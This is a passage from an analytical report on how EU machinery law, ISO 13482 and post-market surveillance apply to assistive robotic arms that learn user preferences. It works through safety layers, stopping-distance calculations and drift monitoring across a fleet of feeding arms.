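The dispute matters even for a company that keeps its preference learner separate from its safety system. An arm that works near someone's face has to locate the face, and the company might use a frozen neural network for this. If that network enforces a minimum distance, it ensures a safety function. The company could assess the network without a notified body under the narrow reading, but would need one under the broad reading.

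The European Commission's forthcoming guide to the Regulation may help. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in April 2026 the Commission's expert group on machinery made AI and cybersecurity priorities for the guide. In October, the editorial group had still not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

On 5 November the expert group endorsed four other chapters, on protection against corruption, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The chapter on corruption covers parts of section 1.2.1, but not the ban on hazardous learning. As of 11 November, ten weeks before the Regulation applies, the AI chapter had not been published. The Commission still planned to publish the full guide, which will not be legally binding, by the end of the year.

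### A learner that performs no safety function

Whether assessment is compulsory depends on the term "safety function", which the regulation defines as a function that "serves to fulfil a protective measure" against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A preference learner's purpose is to make the robot behave as its user likes. If it fulfils no protective measure, its assessment is not compulsory, even though it determines how the arm moves.

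Machinery law has no equivalent of the AI Act's alternative test, which asks whether a failure would endanger people, so a learner could be a safety component under the AI Act and still need no outside assessment as machinery. Applied to parts of the kitchen helper, the definition might work like this:

| Part of the robot | Does it ensure a safety function? | Is a notified body compulsory because of learning? |
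|---|---|---|
| Contact stop with a fixed force limit | Yes | No |
| Contact stop that learns its force limit during use | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen neural network that enforces a minimum distance from the face | Yes | Disputed |
| Learner for speed and clearance, with a separate fixed minimum distance | Probably not | Probably not |
| Learner for speed and clearance, with no other protection | Arguable | Arguable |

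A defender of the Regulation could reply that the learner avoids only the outside assessment. The company must still meet Annex III, including the ban on hazardous learning, and sign a declaration that it has done so. A national authority can request the source code or programming logic included in the technical documentation if it needs them to check compliance. It can also order the company to remove a serious risk even if the product meets every requirement.

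The definition also gives companies a reason to add safeguards that don't depend on learning. If only the learned clearance weight keeps the arm away from someone's face, an assessor could say that the learner fulfils a protective measure. Adding a fixed minimum distance and a contact stop makes the arm safer and probably lets the company avoid assessment by a notified body.

These answers are reasonable for injuries, but less so for the other ways an objective can be wrong. A fixed minimum distance does not help someone whose robot arm has learned to follow a carer's wishes instead of their own. The ergonomics requirements may cover that person's discomfort, but only the company would assess compliance with them before sale.

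### Learning that the manufacturer planned

A machine needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under the regulation, a change is substantial only if it is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" and creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

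A company that sells an arm with an update rule has planned for the arm to learn, so it could argue that no weights the rule produces are ever a substantial modification. The history of the provision supports this argument. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) describes a concern that a machine might no longer meet the safety requirements after someone substantially modified it without the manufacturer's agreement, which is different from a robot learning as its manufacturer intended.

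Even learning that nobody foresaw might not count as a substantial modification. Suppose the kitchen helper learns to bring scalding soup to its owner's mouth. If restoring the factory weights removes the danger, the arm needs no new protective device, so the change doesn't count. It might count if the only solution is to add a temperature sensor that can stop the arm.

The main reply is that if a manufacturer foresaw the learning, its original risk assessment had to cover the resulting hazards, and leaving them out would breach Annex III from the day of sale. If it did not foresee the learning, it can't use the exemption for planned changes.

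This reply works well for a narrow range of weights, where the company can list the possible movements. It is weaker if the company foresaw that the arm would learn but not what it would learn. Annex III refers to hazards from an "intended" evolution, and an arm that mistakes the effects of a user's weak hand for a preference has not evolved as the company intended.

Other parts of Annex III reduce this problem. The manufacturer must consider foreseeable misuse, and foreseeable human errors during operation, such as pressing the wrong switch, must not lead to hazardous situations. Researchers have also published many of the ways reward learning fails, so a company would find it hard to call those failures unforeseeable.

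But the risk assessment takes place before sale, so it only requires the company to consider what its robots might learn. A new conformity assessment would require someone to examine what a particular robot has learned, but this part of the Regulation never requires one if planned learning never counts as a substantial modification.

### Could a user become the manufacturer?

Under Article 18, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it. That person must carry out a new conformity assessment and declare, on their sole responsibility, that the machine complies. Someone who had only corrected a robot's movements would be unable to do this.

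Article 18 exempts non-professional users who modify their own machine for their own use. An owner who retrains the kitchen helper at home therefore does not become its manufacturer. A daughter who retrains her father's robotic arm to feed him fits the exemption less well, because the arm belongs to him and is for his use, though a court might well interpret the exemption broadly enough to cover her. A care home whose staff retrained an arm could not rely on it.

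In practice, the definition of substantial modification protects most of these people, because ordinary corrections use a feature the manufacturer planned. A care home that installs different learning software or removes the limits on the weights faces a greater risk.

Dealers have more reason to be careful, because under Article 17 a distributor is treated as the manufacturer if it modifies a product in a way that might affect compliance, even if no new protective device is needed. A dealer could therefore take on the manufacturer's obligations by running a fitting session that goes beyond the original manufacturer's instructions before handing over the arm.

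The exemption for private users is humane, but if an owner taught an arm something dangerous that its manufacturer could not have foreseen, nobody would have to reassess the arm. The manufacturer would have to correct the arm only if it had reason to believe that the arm did not comply with the Regulation.

### If the robot is a household appliance

None of these rules applies if the kitchen helper counts as an excluded household appliance, as a washing machine with Wi-Fi does (recital 18). The exclusion does not cover electrically operated furniture, so the Regulation might apply to a robot arm built into a motorised bed but not to a free-standing one.

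A kitchen helper with Wi-Fi that is excluded from the Machinery Regulation would fall under the EU's radio equipment directive, which includes general safety objectives but has no equivalent of the regulation's ban on hazardous learning or its limit on the robot's task. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation would cover remaining risks to consumers, and it lists learning functions among the factors to consider when assessing a product's safety. Still, the same robot arm would be subject to more detailed rules on learning in a factory than in a frail person's home.

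A manufacturer could not rely confidently on the exclusion. Lawmakers had appliances like washing machines in mind, and a general-purpose arm that moves around people has hazards that those appliances lack. The cautious course would be to follow Annex III anyway.

### The AI requirements still to come

In July 2026, the AI Omnibus ended the AI Act's direct application to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation has become the main framework for AI that performs safety functions in machines. In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's Annex III. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) says the Commission "will be able to" do this, but the final text requires it. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the Regulation itself starts to apply.

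The Official Journal of the European Union lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must reflect. They include the requirements for risk management, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list also includes the duty to control feedback loops, so some learning robots will eventually have to meet a version of it. The list does not include the AI Act's exemption for predetermined learning, and machinery keeps its own definition of a substantial modification. Until there are machinery standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

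These requirements will probably not close the gap for preference learners, because they will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. A machine component normally falls into that class only if it is a safety component and the machine needs third-party assessment. The kitchen helper's learner might meet the first condition because its failure could endanger someone. But if nothing else in the robot requires assessment by a notified body, the learner does not meet the second condition and the new requirements do not apply.

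If the robot also had a contact stop that learns, it would need a third-party assessment, which might change the result. It is unclear whether the preference learner would then be high-risk too, because the notified body would examine only the contact stop.

The Commission could deal with this without a new law. Article 6 of the Machinery Regulation lets it add a category to the compulsory list if the category presents a serious inherent risk and meets a further condition, such as using a new technology for which existing risk assessment methods are uncertain. Robots that learn their objectives and work near people's faces might qualify. But the Commission must also consider past accidents and at least four years of data on harm, and robots not yet on sale have no such record.

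## Can fixed safety limits make a learned objective harmless?

Machinery law gives the maker of a learning arm a reason to add safeguards that don't learn. Engineers have a more direct reason, which is that a separate layer limiting the arm's speed, force and reach should prevent it from hitting anyone hard enough to injure them, whatever weights it has learned. The maker could test that layer once and let the objective change. ISO 13482, the safety standard for robots in close contact with people, already relies on limits like these.

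### What ISO 13482 asks of a manufacturer

The first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), requires the manufacturer to identify the robot's hazards, estimate the risk from each and reduce it to an acceptable level. It lists eight matters that need particular attention. The first is the uncertainty of the robot's decisions and the hazards that wrong decisions could cause. Another is how much users vary in knowledge and physical condition.

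The manufacturer must reduce risks in the same order as under machinery law, first through inherently safe design, then through protective measures, and then through information for users. Design comes first because a safeguard can fail and people may ignore a warning. For a feeding arm, that might mean a soft spoon and a motor too weak to bruise anyone. This order suits a robot that learns, since the motor stays weak whatever objective the software learns.

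If a protective measure depends on a control system, the manufacturer must also decide how reliable that system has to be. A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades reliability in performance levels from a to e. At level d, the control system should have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of use. If a company has 1,800 feeding arms in use, each running for an hour and a half a day, they run for about a million hours a year in total, so the company should expect less than one such failure a year. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2019), a guide to applying the standard, manufacturers choose the level based on how severe and how likely the harm would be.

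These levels describe whether a safeguard works when needed, but a reliable safeguard can still enforce the wrong limit. A contact stop set to 50 newtons might trigger at that force almost every time, even if it is too much for a frail person's cheek. In the 2014 edition, ISO warned that there was no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, a 2021 review, also reports that few safe limit values and validated tests are available for robots used in therapy.

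### Wrong decisions and learning in the two editions

In June 2026, the second edition was still a final draft in the approval phase, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics*, and ISO listed the 2014 edition as current. The testing company Intertek offers a webinar, Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on what it calls "EN ISO 13482:2026". This suggests publication in 2026 but does not confirm it. The public draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), gives a good idea of the changes:

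| | 2014 edition | 2024 draft of the second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | Non-medical personal care robots, mainly mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers | Non-medical service robots for personal or professional use, whether stationary, mobile or wearable |
| Autonomous decisions | One clause, about a page long | One clause, about a page long |
| Reliability of safety controls | Recommended levels for typical robots | A binding annex of performance requirements |
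| Learning | No separate clause | No separate clause, and not among the listed main changes |
| Main additions | | Cybersecurity, data protection, robots that use lifts, and more detail on wearable robots |

In its 2019 guide, ISO predicted that robots would become more autonomous and that future revisions would probably expand the clause on autonomous decisions. The draft is much longer than the first edition (124 pages, up from 79), but that clause is about the same length. The final text may go further, since Intertek's webinar covers the influence of software and AI on safety.

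The guide makes the manufacturer fully responsible for what a robot does autonomously, and a person who uses the robot as intended is not responsible for harm from its decisions. But if someone alters the software beyond the manufacturer's stated limits, whoever is responsible for the alteration must carry out a new risk assessment. A diner who answers the arm's questions is using it as intended, so the company probably remains responsible for the resulting weights. However, ISO gave this guidance for robots that made simple decisions and did not discuss users who teach a robot what to aim for.

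One of the guide's worked examples is a 150-kilogram robot that fetches objects and pours drinks for elderly people at home. To simplify the risk assessment, the manufacturer excludes knives and very hot objects. If the robot could learn and the family later taught it to bring hot tea, the original assessment would not cover that task. The manufacturer would need a safeguard that recognised a hot cup, because a speed limit alone would allow the robot to carry it.

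### Standards for medical robots

Both editions exclude medical devices, so neither directly covers a feeding arm sold to people with paralysis. IEC 60601-1 is the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. The more specific IEC 80601-2-78 (2019) covers medical robots that help with rehabilitation or compensate for a disability. *Robot-Aided Systems for Improving the Assessment of Upper Limb Spasticity* names it as relevant to rehabilitation robots. The technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017) gives guidance on medical equipment with some autonomy.

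IEC 60601-1 uses the term "essential performance" for a clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Delivering food might qualify for someone who cannot eat without the arm. A learned objective that made the arm stop offering food would then be a safety problem. But the manufacturer decides what counts as acceptable performance, and an arm that delivers every meal at an unpleasant pace would probably pass.

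A robot can need both sets of standards. ISO's guide gives the example of one that serves food and also dispenses medication to a patient. The kitchen helper would need both if its maker intended it to hand out tablets.

### How a safety layer overrides a command

The learner scores possible movements and passes the best one to the safety layer. The layer checks whether the movement would break a limit and, if so, replaces it with a slower movement, a different path or a stop. The learner cannot change the limits.

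Industrial robots that work beside people use two such limits. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains how they fit together. Engineers first work out how fast the robot can be moving when it touches each part of the body without exceeding a threshold for force and pressure. They then calculate how far from a person the robot must start slowing to reach that speed before contact. This distance depends on the robot and its software, so a company cannot simply copy it from another product.

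The calculation is similar for a feeding arm. Suppose the arm must be able to stop at the edge of a zone around the diner's face, and may enter the zone only at a crawl. If *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its braking deceleration and *d* the distance left to the edge, the layer allows a speed only if:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

The first term is how far the arm travels before it starts to brake, and the second is how far it travels while braking. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, an arm moving at 0.4 metres per second needs 12 centimetres to stop. If the learner commands that speed with 5 centimetres left, the layer reduces it to 0.23 metres per second.

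The reward weights do not appear in the formula, so the company can test the stopping distance without knowing them. This is the approach's main attraction. More advanced layers use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how much margin remains before the robot breaks a limit. The layer then picks the command closest to the learner's command among those that don't use up this margin too quickly.

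Assessors also know how to test these limits. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), an outside assessment typically combines a review of the design documents or source code with physical experiments. To check whether sensors detect people, testers use stand-in objects, some of which are covered in black material that reflects only 1.8% of light, to imitate corduroy trousers. The standard for driverless industrial trucks specifies two cylinders, one representing a standing person and the other a person lying down.

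### Where the layer can fail

The calculation above assumes that the diner sits still. If the layer must allow for a diner who leans forward at 0.3 metres per second while the arm is braking, the permitted speed with 5 centimetres left falls from 0.23 to about 0.05 metres per second. Allowing for errors in locating the face reduces it further. Designing the layer for the worst case is safer but slows the arm even for diners who never lean forward.

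The arm also has to touch the diner. ISO distinguishes "allowed contact", such as a spoon entering the mouth, from unintended contact, such as an elbow joint hitting the forehead. A rule that kept the arm away from people would stop it from feeding the diner, so over the last few centimetres the company has to rely on a force limit, for which good data are scarce.

Stopping can be dangerous too. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* points out that safety standards often recommend emergency stops, but a robot that suddenly freezes while dressing someone or helping them balance could hurt them. An exoskeleton that stops mid-stride could cause a fall. ISO accepts in its guide that a robot can sometimes become safe by slowing down or steering around a person instead. The designer has to choose the right response for each situation, and the choice can depend on what the learner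 was trying to do.

A learned objective can also make the arm rely constantly on its safety layer. After the diner's two answers, the arm's top choice is approach C, the fastest and closest of the three. If the layer slows C down, the software will still choose C for every later spoonful. A limit that the company meant to apply rarely would then apply routinely, so the company should choose one that people can tolerate hundreds of times a week. The software also has to learn from the movement the diner actually saw. If it treats a complaint about the slowed-down movement as a complaint about C at full speed, it will update the weights wrongly.

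There is little evidence from assistive robots that learn. Liu and colleagues tested an exoskeleton kept within a safe range, but those sessions total less than two hours, far too little to show how a safety layer would perform over years of daily use. The best clinical evidence comes from the iLet trial, where the caps on insulin apparently left two children with too little, so limits can cause harm as well as prevent it.

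### An arm that obeys every limit

Suppose that the layer works perfectly and the arm never moves faster than 0.2 metres per second or presses too hard. The plate is 40 centimetres from the diner's mouth, so the spoon takes 2 seconds each way. If scooping takes 3 seconds, the arm can offer a spoonful every 7 seconds. A diner who needs 15 seconds to chew and swallow can be offered food more than twice as fast as they can eat it.

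Many diners would keep their mouths closed and wait, but someone with dementia or poor control of their mouth might accept the food and choke. Choking is a physical injury, and none of the limits on speed, force or workspace would prevent it. The diner may have done nothing wrong. They said they preferred the faster of two approaches, perhaps when they were hungry at the start of a meal, and the learner applied that preference to every spoonful.

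The company could lower the speed limit, but this is a poor way to control the pace of a meal. To leave 15 seconds between spoonfuls, the spoon would have to travel at about 7 centimetres per second. A diner who needs 45 seconds would have to wait while it approached at 2 centimetres per second. It would be much better to set a minimum interval between spoonfuls.

### Which harms can a limit express?

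*Physical AI* (2026) explains that a safety layer can prevent a harm only if someone has first expressed it as a requirement that a machine can check. The survey describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous commands. A command can be unsafe in itself, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or too short. A robot can also do harm by failing to issue a command. Speed and force limits are best at catching commands that are unsafe in themselves.

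Omitted commands are harder to guard against, because an arm that never moves satisfies every limit on speed, force and workspace. In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The distinction matters for runtime verification, in which a separate program checks a system's behaviour against formal rules as the system operates. The program can detect when the arm exceeds a force limit. But it can never prove that the arm has broken a rule to feed the diner "eventually", because the arm might still feed them later. The rule needs a deadline, such as offering food within a minute of the diner's request.

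Someone must also translate the requirement into a formal rule. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that engineers could not yet turn written standards into formal specifications that software could check. "Do not rush the diner" is harder to translate than "press with less than 20 newtons." Fisher and colleagues also argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as well as what it did. For example, an arm might feed someone quickly because the person is hungry or because it has learned to hurry from a carer, and a monitor that checks only speed would treat both cases the same.

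Sorting the harms by whether a fixed limit can express them involves some judgement, but the result might look like this:

| Harm | Possible limit | Can a fixed limit express it? |
|---|---|---|
| The spoon hits the cheek | Maximum speed and force | Yes, though safe values for frail people are uncertain |
| The arm traps a finger | Minimum gaps and maximum force | Yes |
| The arm reaches towards the eyes | A forbidden zone | Yes, if the sensors locate the face correctly |
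| Food arrives before the diner has swallowed | Minimum interval between spoonfuls | Partly, because swallowing time varies |
| The arm neglects a hungry diner | Maximum waiting time | Partly, but the layer needs a way to get the diner fed |
| An exoskeleton helps too much | Maximum assistance | Partly, because the right amount changes during recovery |
| The robot obeys a carer instead of the user | A list of people allowed to teach it | Hardly, because the carer may be speaking for the user |
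| The robot gradually changes what the user wants | None that is obvious | No |

Robot standards concentrate on the harms near the top of the table. *ARC* (2026) notes that ISO's standards evaluate collision forces, emergency stops and the space in which a robot moves, but not whether it can recognise the limits of its authority or when it should decline to act. Both editions of ISO 13482 do mention stress as well as physical hazards, and the draft of the second has a section on mental stress. A British standard, BS 8611 (2016), goes further, listing 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups (*Robot Accident Investigation*, 2020). Such a list can remind a manufacturer to consider a harm, but someone still has to decide how a robot could detect it.

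### The case for more limits

An engineer could reply that the lower rows of the table only show work that hasn't been finished. A minimum interval between spoonfuls would deal with most of the choking risk. If the diner waited too long, the layer could restore the factory weights or call a carer. A therapist could cap an exoskeleton's assistance, and a face-recognition camera could make the arm ignore corrections from strangers. Each of these limits would work whatever objective the robot learned, and a company could test each one before sale.

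This is a good argument, and a company would be careless to ignore it. But the extra limits have drawbacks. A meal of 40 spoonfuls takes 10 minutes at 15-second intervals and 30 minutes at 45-second intervals. If the company chooses the longer interval to protect the slowest eaters, everyone else's food gets cold. They also can't teach the arm a faster pace, which may be why they wanted an arm that learns.

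A sensor that detected swallowing would let each diner eat at their own speed, but it would make mistakes. If it missed 5% of swallows and wrongly reported a swallow for another 5% of spoonfuls, then in a 40-spoonful meal the diner would be left waiting about twice and offered food too early about twice. The company could make the sensor more cautious, which would reduce the early spoonfuls but increase the waits. Once the arm relied on the sensor to prevent choking, the sensor would also be part of a safety function and would need a suitable performance level.

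Limits can also conflict. A cap on assistance encourages an exoskeleton's wearer to use their own muscles, but a wearer who needs more help than the cap allows on a bad day might fall. The designer could instead cap average assistance over a week, so that the exoskeleton could give extra help when the wearer was tired. That would prevent some falls, but it would also let the device do nearly all the work for several days before the limit took effect.

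For timing and assistance, a reasonable compromise is to let a professional set the limit for each person, as clinicians do for the adaptive brain stimulator. A speech therapist could watch the diner eat, set the shortest safe interval at 20 seconds, and let the learner find which interval the diner prefers from 20 seconds up. Anyone could then read and check the minimum setting. The therapist would have to return if the diner's swallowing got worse.

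Personal limits depend on who sets them, however. If no therapist is available, the carer who hurries the diner may also choose the interval, and a setting of 5 seconds would protect nobody. ISO 13482 doesn't settle whose wishes should count. Its 2014 edition defines a "user" as either the person who operates the robot or the person who benefits from it, so the carer and the diner both qualify. Face recognition could identify which of them was giving a correction, but many people with severe disabilities need someone else to press the buttons for them, so an arm that ignored the carer's corrections would sometimes ignore the diner's wishes too.

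## Would surveillance after sale detect a bad objective?

A safety layer cannot detect whether an arm is following a carer's wishes instead of the diner's, or whether an interval that a therapist set last year is still long enough. The manufacturer might find out by monitoring its robots in people's homes. Post-market surveillance is the duty to collect evidence about a product in use and act on it. It is appealing for a robot that keeps learning because it continues for as long as the objective can change.

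### What manufacturers have to report

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the American reporting duties. A manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to its device, and about any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or 5 if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and nursing homes also have reporting duties, but a diner at home does not.

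A manufacturer that corrects or withdraws devices to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within 10 working days. Most recalls are voluntary, though the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. The agency can also order a surveillance study of some Class II and III devices, but not of a Class I feeding arm.

Suppose an arm has learned to offer food too fast, and its user coughs at some meals. A cough is not a serious injury, and the manufacturer could again argue that an arm following its update rule has not malfunctioned. The manufacturer would probably have to report the problem only if someone choked, or if it accepted that the arm was not performing as intended and that someone could choke next time.

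The EU's MDR goes further by requiring manufacturers to gather data actively, under a surveillance plan with indicators and threshold values. The manufacturer of a Class I arm must write a surveillance report, update it when necessary and show it to the national authority on request. The manufacturer of a Class IIa exoskeleton must update a periodic safety report at least every two years, though the European Commission has proposed lengthening this interval. Both manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. Serious incidents include those that could have led to death or a serious decline in health but did not.

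The MDR also requires trend reports, which come closest to detecting the coughing. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of lesser incidents if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefits and risks. The manufacturer itself sets the expected frequency and the method of comparison.

The AI Act will also require a monitoring plan for high-risk systems, from August 2028 for those in medical devices. The provider must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The maker of a learning exoskeleton could include this plan in its MDR plan. A Class I feeding arm is normally not high-risk, so its maker would not need the AI Act plan.

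The law requires less of the kitchen helper's maker. In the United States, the maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury. In the EU, it must report accidents that cause death or serious harm. The Machinery Regulation also requires it to test samples and investigate complaints where the risks justify doing so. None of these laws requires the maker to look for gradual changes in what its robots have learned.

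### What the reports have caught

Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse event reports for AI devices cleared through 510(k). They linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, and most concerned either a laboratory system for identifying microbes or a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues caution that this does not mean those products are worse than the others. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often each device is used.

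The reports also lacked detail. None gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports classified the event as a death, but the text of both indicated that the device was not responsible. The maker of the glucose monitor tried to investigate some complaints but gave up when users stopped responding, which could easily happen with a home robot too.

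Better forms would not solve the main problem, which is that the system collects individual events. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the software was wrong. An error would appear only across many patients. Gradual drift is not an adverse event, so manufacturers have no way to report it in the database. People also have little reason to report a product that is merely unhelpful. Babic and colleagues give the example of doctors who quietly ignore a poor triage tool. A diner who dislikes an arm's pace might likewise put the arm in a cupboard.

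A separate review of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 found 489 adverse event reports, which involved only 36 of the devices. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices, mostly because of software problems, and 26 of those had no linked adverse event report. Companies must often have found the fault another way, unless there were reports that the researchers could not match to the devices.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, added safety notices from 18 European countries to the American reports. Of 903 devices, 43 were recalled, and 22 of those appeared in neither source. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, as a robot does, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Hardware can fail in ways unrelated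 to AI, so the gap is only weak evidence about learning. The problems most often reported for recalled products concerned how people used the device.

Almost all the devices in these figures stay locked between releases. A recall also depends on the fault being shared by a model or a batch, so that the company can correct every unit in the same way. If 20 arms have learned something harmful, the company has to find those 20 or restore the factory weights on every arm, which would erase what the other diners have taught theirs.

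### What the FDA has done since

FDA asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which data they rely on (such as device logs or patients' own reports), and what should trigger a closer look. It accepted comments until 1 December 2025 and said it was not proposing any policy.

The most concrete development since then is a contract with ECRI, a patient safety organisation, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help it develop a way to measure AI devices over time in clinical use. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems to include AI. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the project will analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards,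 and that hospitals can join until March 2027. A network of hospitals would not cover a feeding arm in a private home.

Formal guidance is slower. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finishing it among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

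An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 goes further, though only for generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The FDA's suggestions include repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for drift. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

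Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the ideas for monitoring may need new legal powers. The FDA has previously suggested accepting less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to do so. If it accepted this exchange for generative AI, it might also accept it for other devices. A company could then argue that its robotic arm needs less testing before sale because monitoring will catch the failures, but that argument depends on how well the monitoring works.

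### Why a learned objective is harder to monitor

Most methods for detecting drift compare one group of patients with another. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that reliably detected differences between two hospitals' patients once it had batches of about 500. Such groups are hard to assemble for a feeding arm, because it usually has one user and no other arm has learned quite the same objective.

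Babic and colleagues also propose checking that a device treats similar patients similarly. This is a sensible test for software that detects skin cancer, but a robotic feeding arm that learns preferences should treat two medically identical diners differently if one likes to eat fast. A difference in how the arm treats them could mean that it is working properly, or it could be the first sign of a fault.

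Satisfaction scores are little help, because they would usually come from the same diner or carer whose answers train the arm. The company needs a measure that the software never learns from. For example, it could count how often the diner stops the arm mid-movement. But if the software learned from those stops, it might learn to prevent them without fixing their cause.

Independent measures are intrusive. Detecting a cough requires a microphone at the dinner table, and working out who pressed the switch may require a camera. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, notes that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives health data extra protection. The arm could process the sound itself and send the company only a daily count of coughs, which would reveal much less. But even the learned weights can reveal a health problem, since a diner who keeps teaching the arm to slow down may be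 losing the ability to swallow.

### Two thousand feeding arms

Suppose a company has 2,000 arms in use, each serving three meals a day, and diners normally cough at 1% of meals. On 20 of the arms (1%), a bad objective raises this to 5%. The average for the whole fleet becomes:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% = 1.04%

That is about 62 meals a day with coughing instead of 60. If the company knew the normal rate was exactly 1%, and if nothing else affected coughing, it would need about 390,000 meals to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The fleet serves that many in 65 days. But a winter cold that raised the rate to 1.1% would have more than twice the effect of the 20 bad arms, and even a correct alarm would not identify which arms were bad.

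The company could instead count coughs on each arm separately and investigate any arm that reaches a threshold. With thresholds chosen to keep false alarms to a few, the expected results are:

| Monitoring period | Meals per arm | Meals with coughing that trigger an alarm | Bad arms found, out of 20 | False alarms, among 1,980 good arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 days | 90 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
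| 90 days | 270 | 9 | 19 | 4 |

So monitoring each arm can detect a bad objective, but it takes about three months. In that time, the 20 diners would have coughed at around 216 more meals than they should have, and one of them might have had a serious choking incident.

The calculation also favors the company by assuming that every diner starts with the same risk. Someone with a swallowing disorder might cough at 5% of meals whatever the arm does, and someone whose illness is progressing will cough more each month. To separate the arm's effect from the illness, the arm could switch at random between the factory weights and the learned ones for each meal. Distinguishing a 5% coughing rate from a 1% rate would take about 220 meals with each set of weights, or five months in total, and the diner would have the less familiar weights half the time.

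These tests also fail if the weights keep changing. With weekly learning, each objective lasts only 21 meals, and about a third of the bad arms would go that long without a cough. This is another reason for the company to restrict learning to occasional fitting sessions.

Grouping the arms by what they have learned is quicker. Suppose the 20 bad arms are among the 100 that give the most weight to speed relative to clearance. Those 100 serve 3,000 meals in ten days, and diners would cough at about 54 of them instead of 30, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The company could then examine those arms first. This works only if the bad arms have similar weights, and the same weights may suit one diner and endanger another. Diners who choose speed may also swallow better than average, which would hide part of the effect. The company also needs to know the arms' weights.

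Coughing is a favourable case for surveillance because a sensor can detect it and everyone agrees that it is bad. If 20 robotic arms had learned to follow a carer's wishes rather than the user's, or 20 exoskeletons gave so much help that their wearers recovered more slowly, there might be no event to count.

### What a log of the objective would hold

An investigator who finds a suspicious arm needs to know how it came to behave that way. A record of commands alone, like the one the FDA requires of insulin controllers, would not explain this. A useful log for the feeding arm would contain more:

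| Entry | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer | A preferred to B, left-hand switch | Whether the diner nearly always presses the same switch |
| Who answered | Carer, using their own code | Whose wishes the arm has learned |
| Weights before and after | (1, 1) to (1.26, 0.69) | When the arm began to choose the closer approach |
| Software version | Clearance measured from the spoon tip | Whether an update changed what the weights mean |
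| Action by the safety layer | Approach C slowed down | Which movement the diner actually experienced |

Storage is not an obstacle. Three answers a day come to 1,095 entries a year, or about a megabyte at a kilobyte each.

Because the update rule is fixed, an investigator could replay the log from the factory weights and check that this produces the current weights. They could also leave out the carer's answers to see what the diner alone would have taught, though only roughly, because the carer's earlier answers influenced which questions the arm asked later. The log's record of who answered is its least reliable entry, since a carer may press the switch on the diner's instructions.

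The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify risks and support monitoring, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither these rules nor the Machinery Regulation's rules on records explicitly require a history of reward weights.

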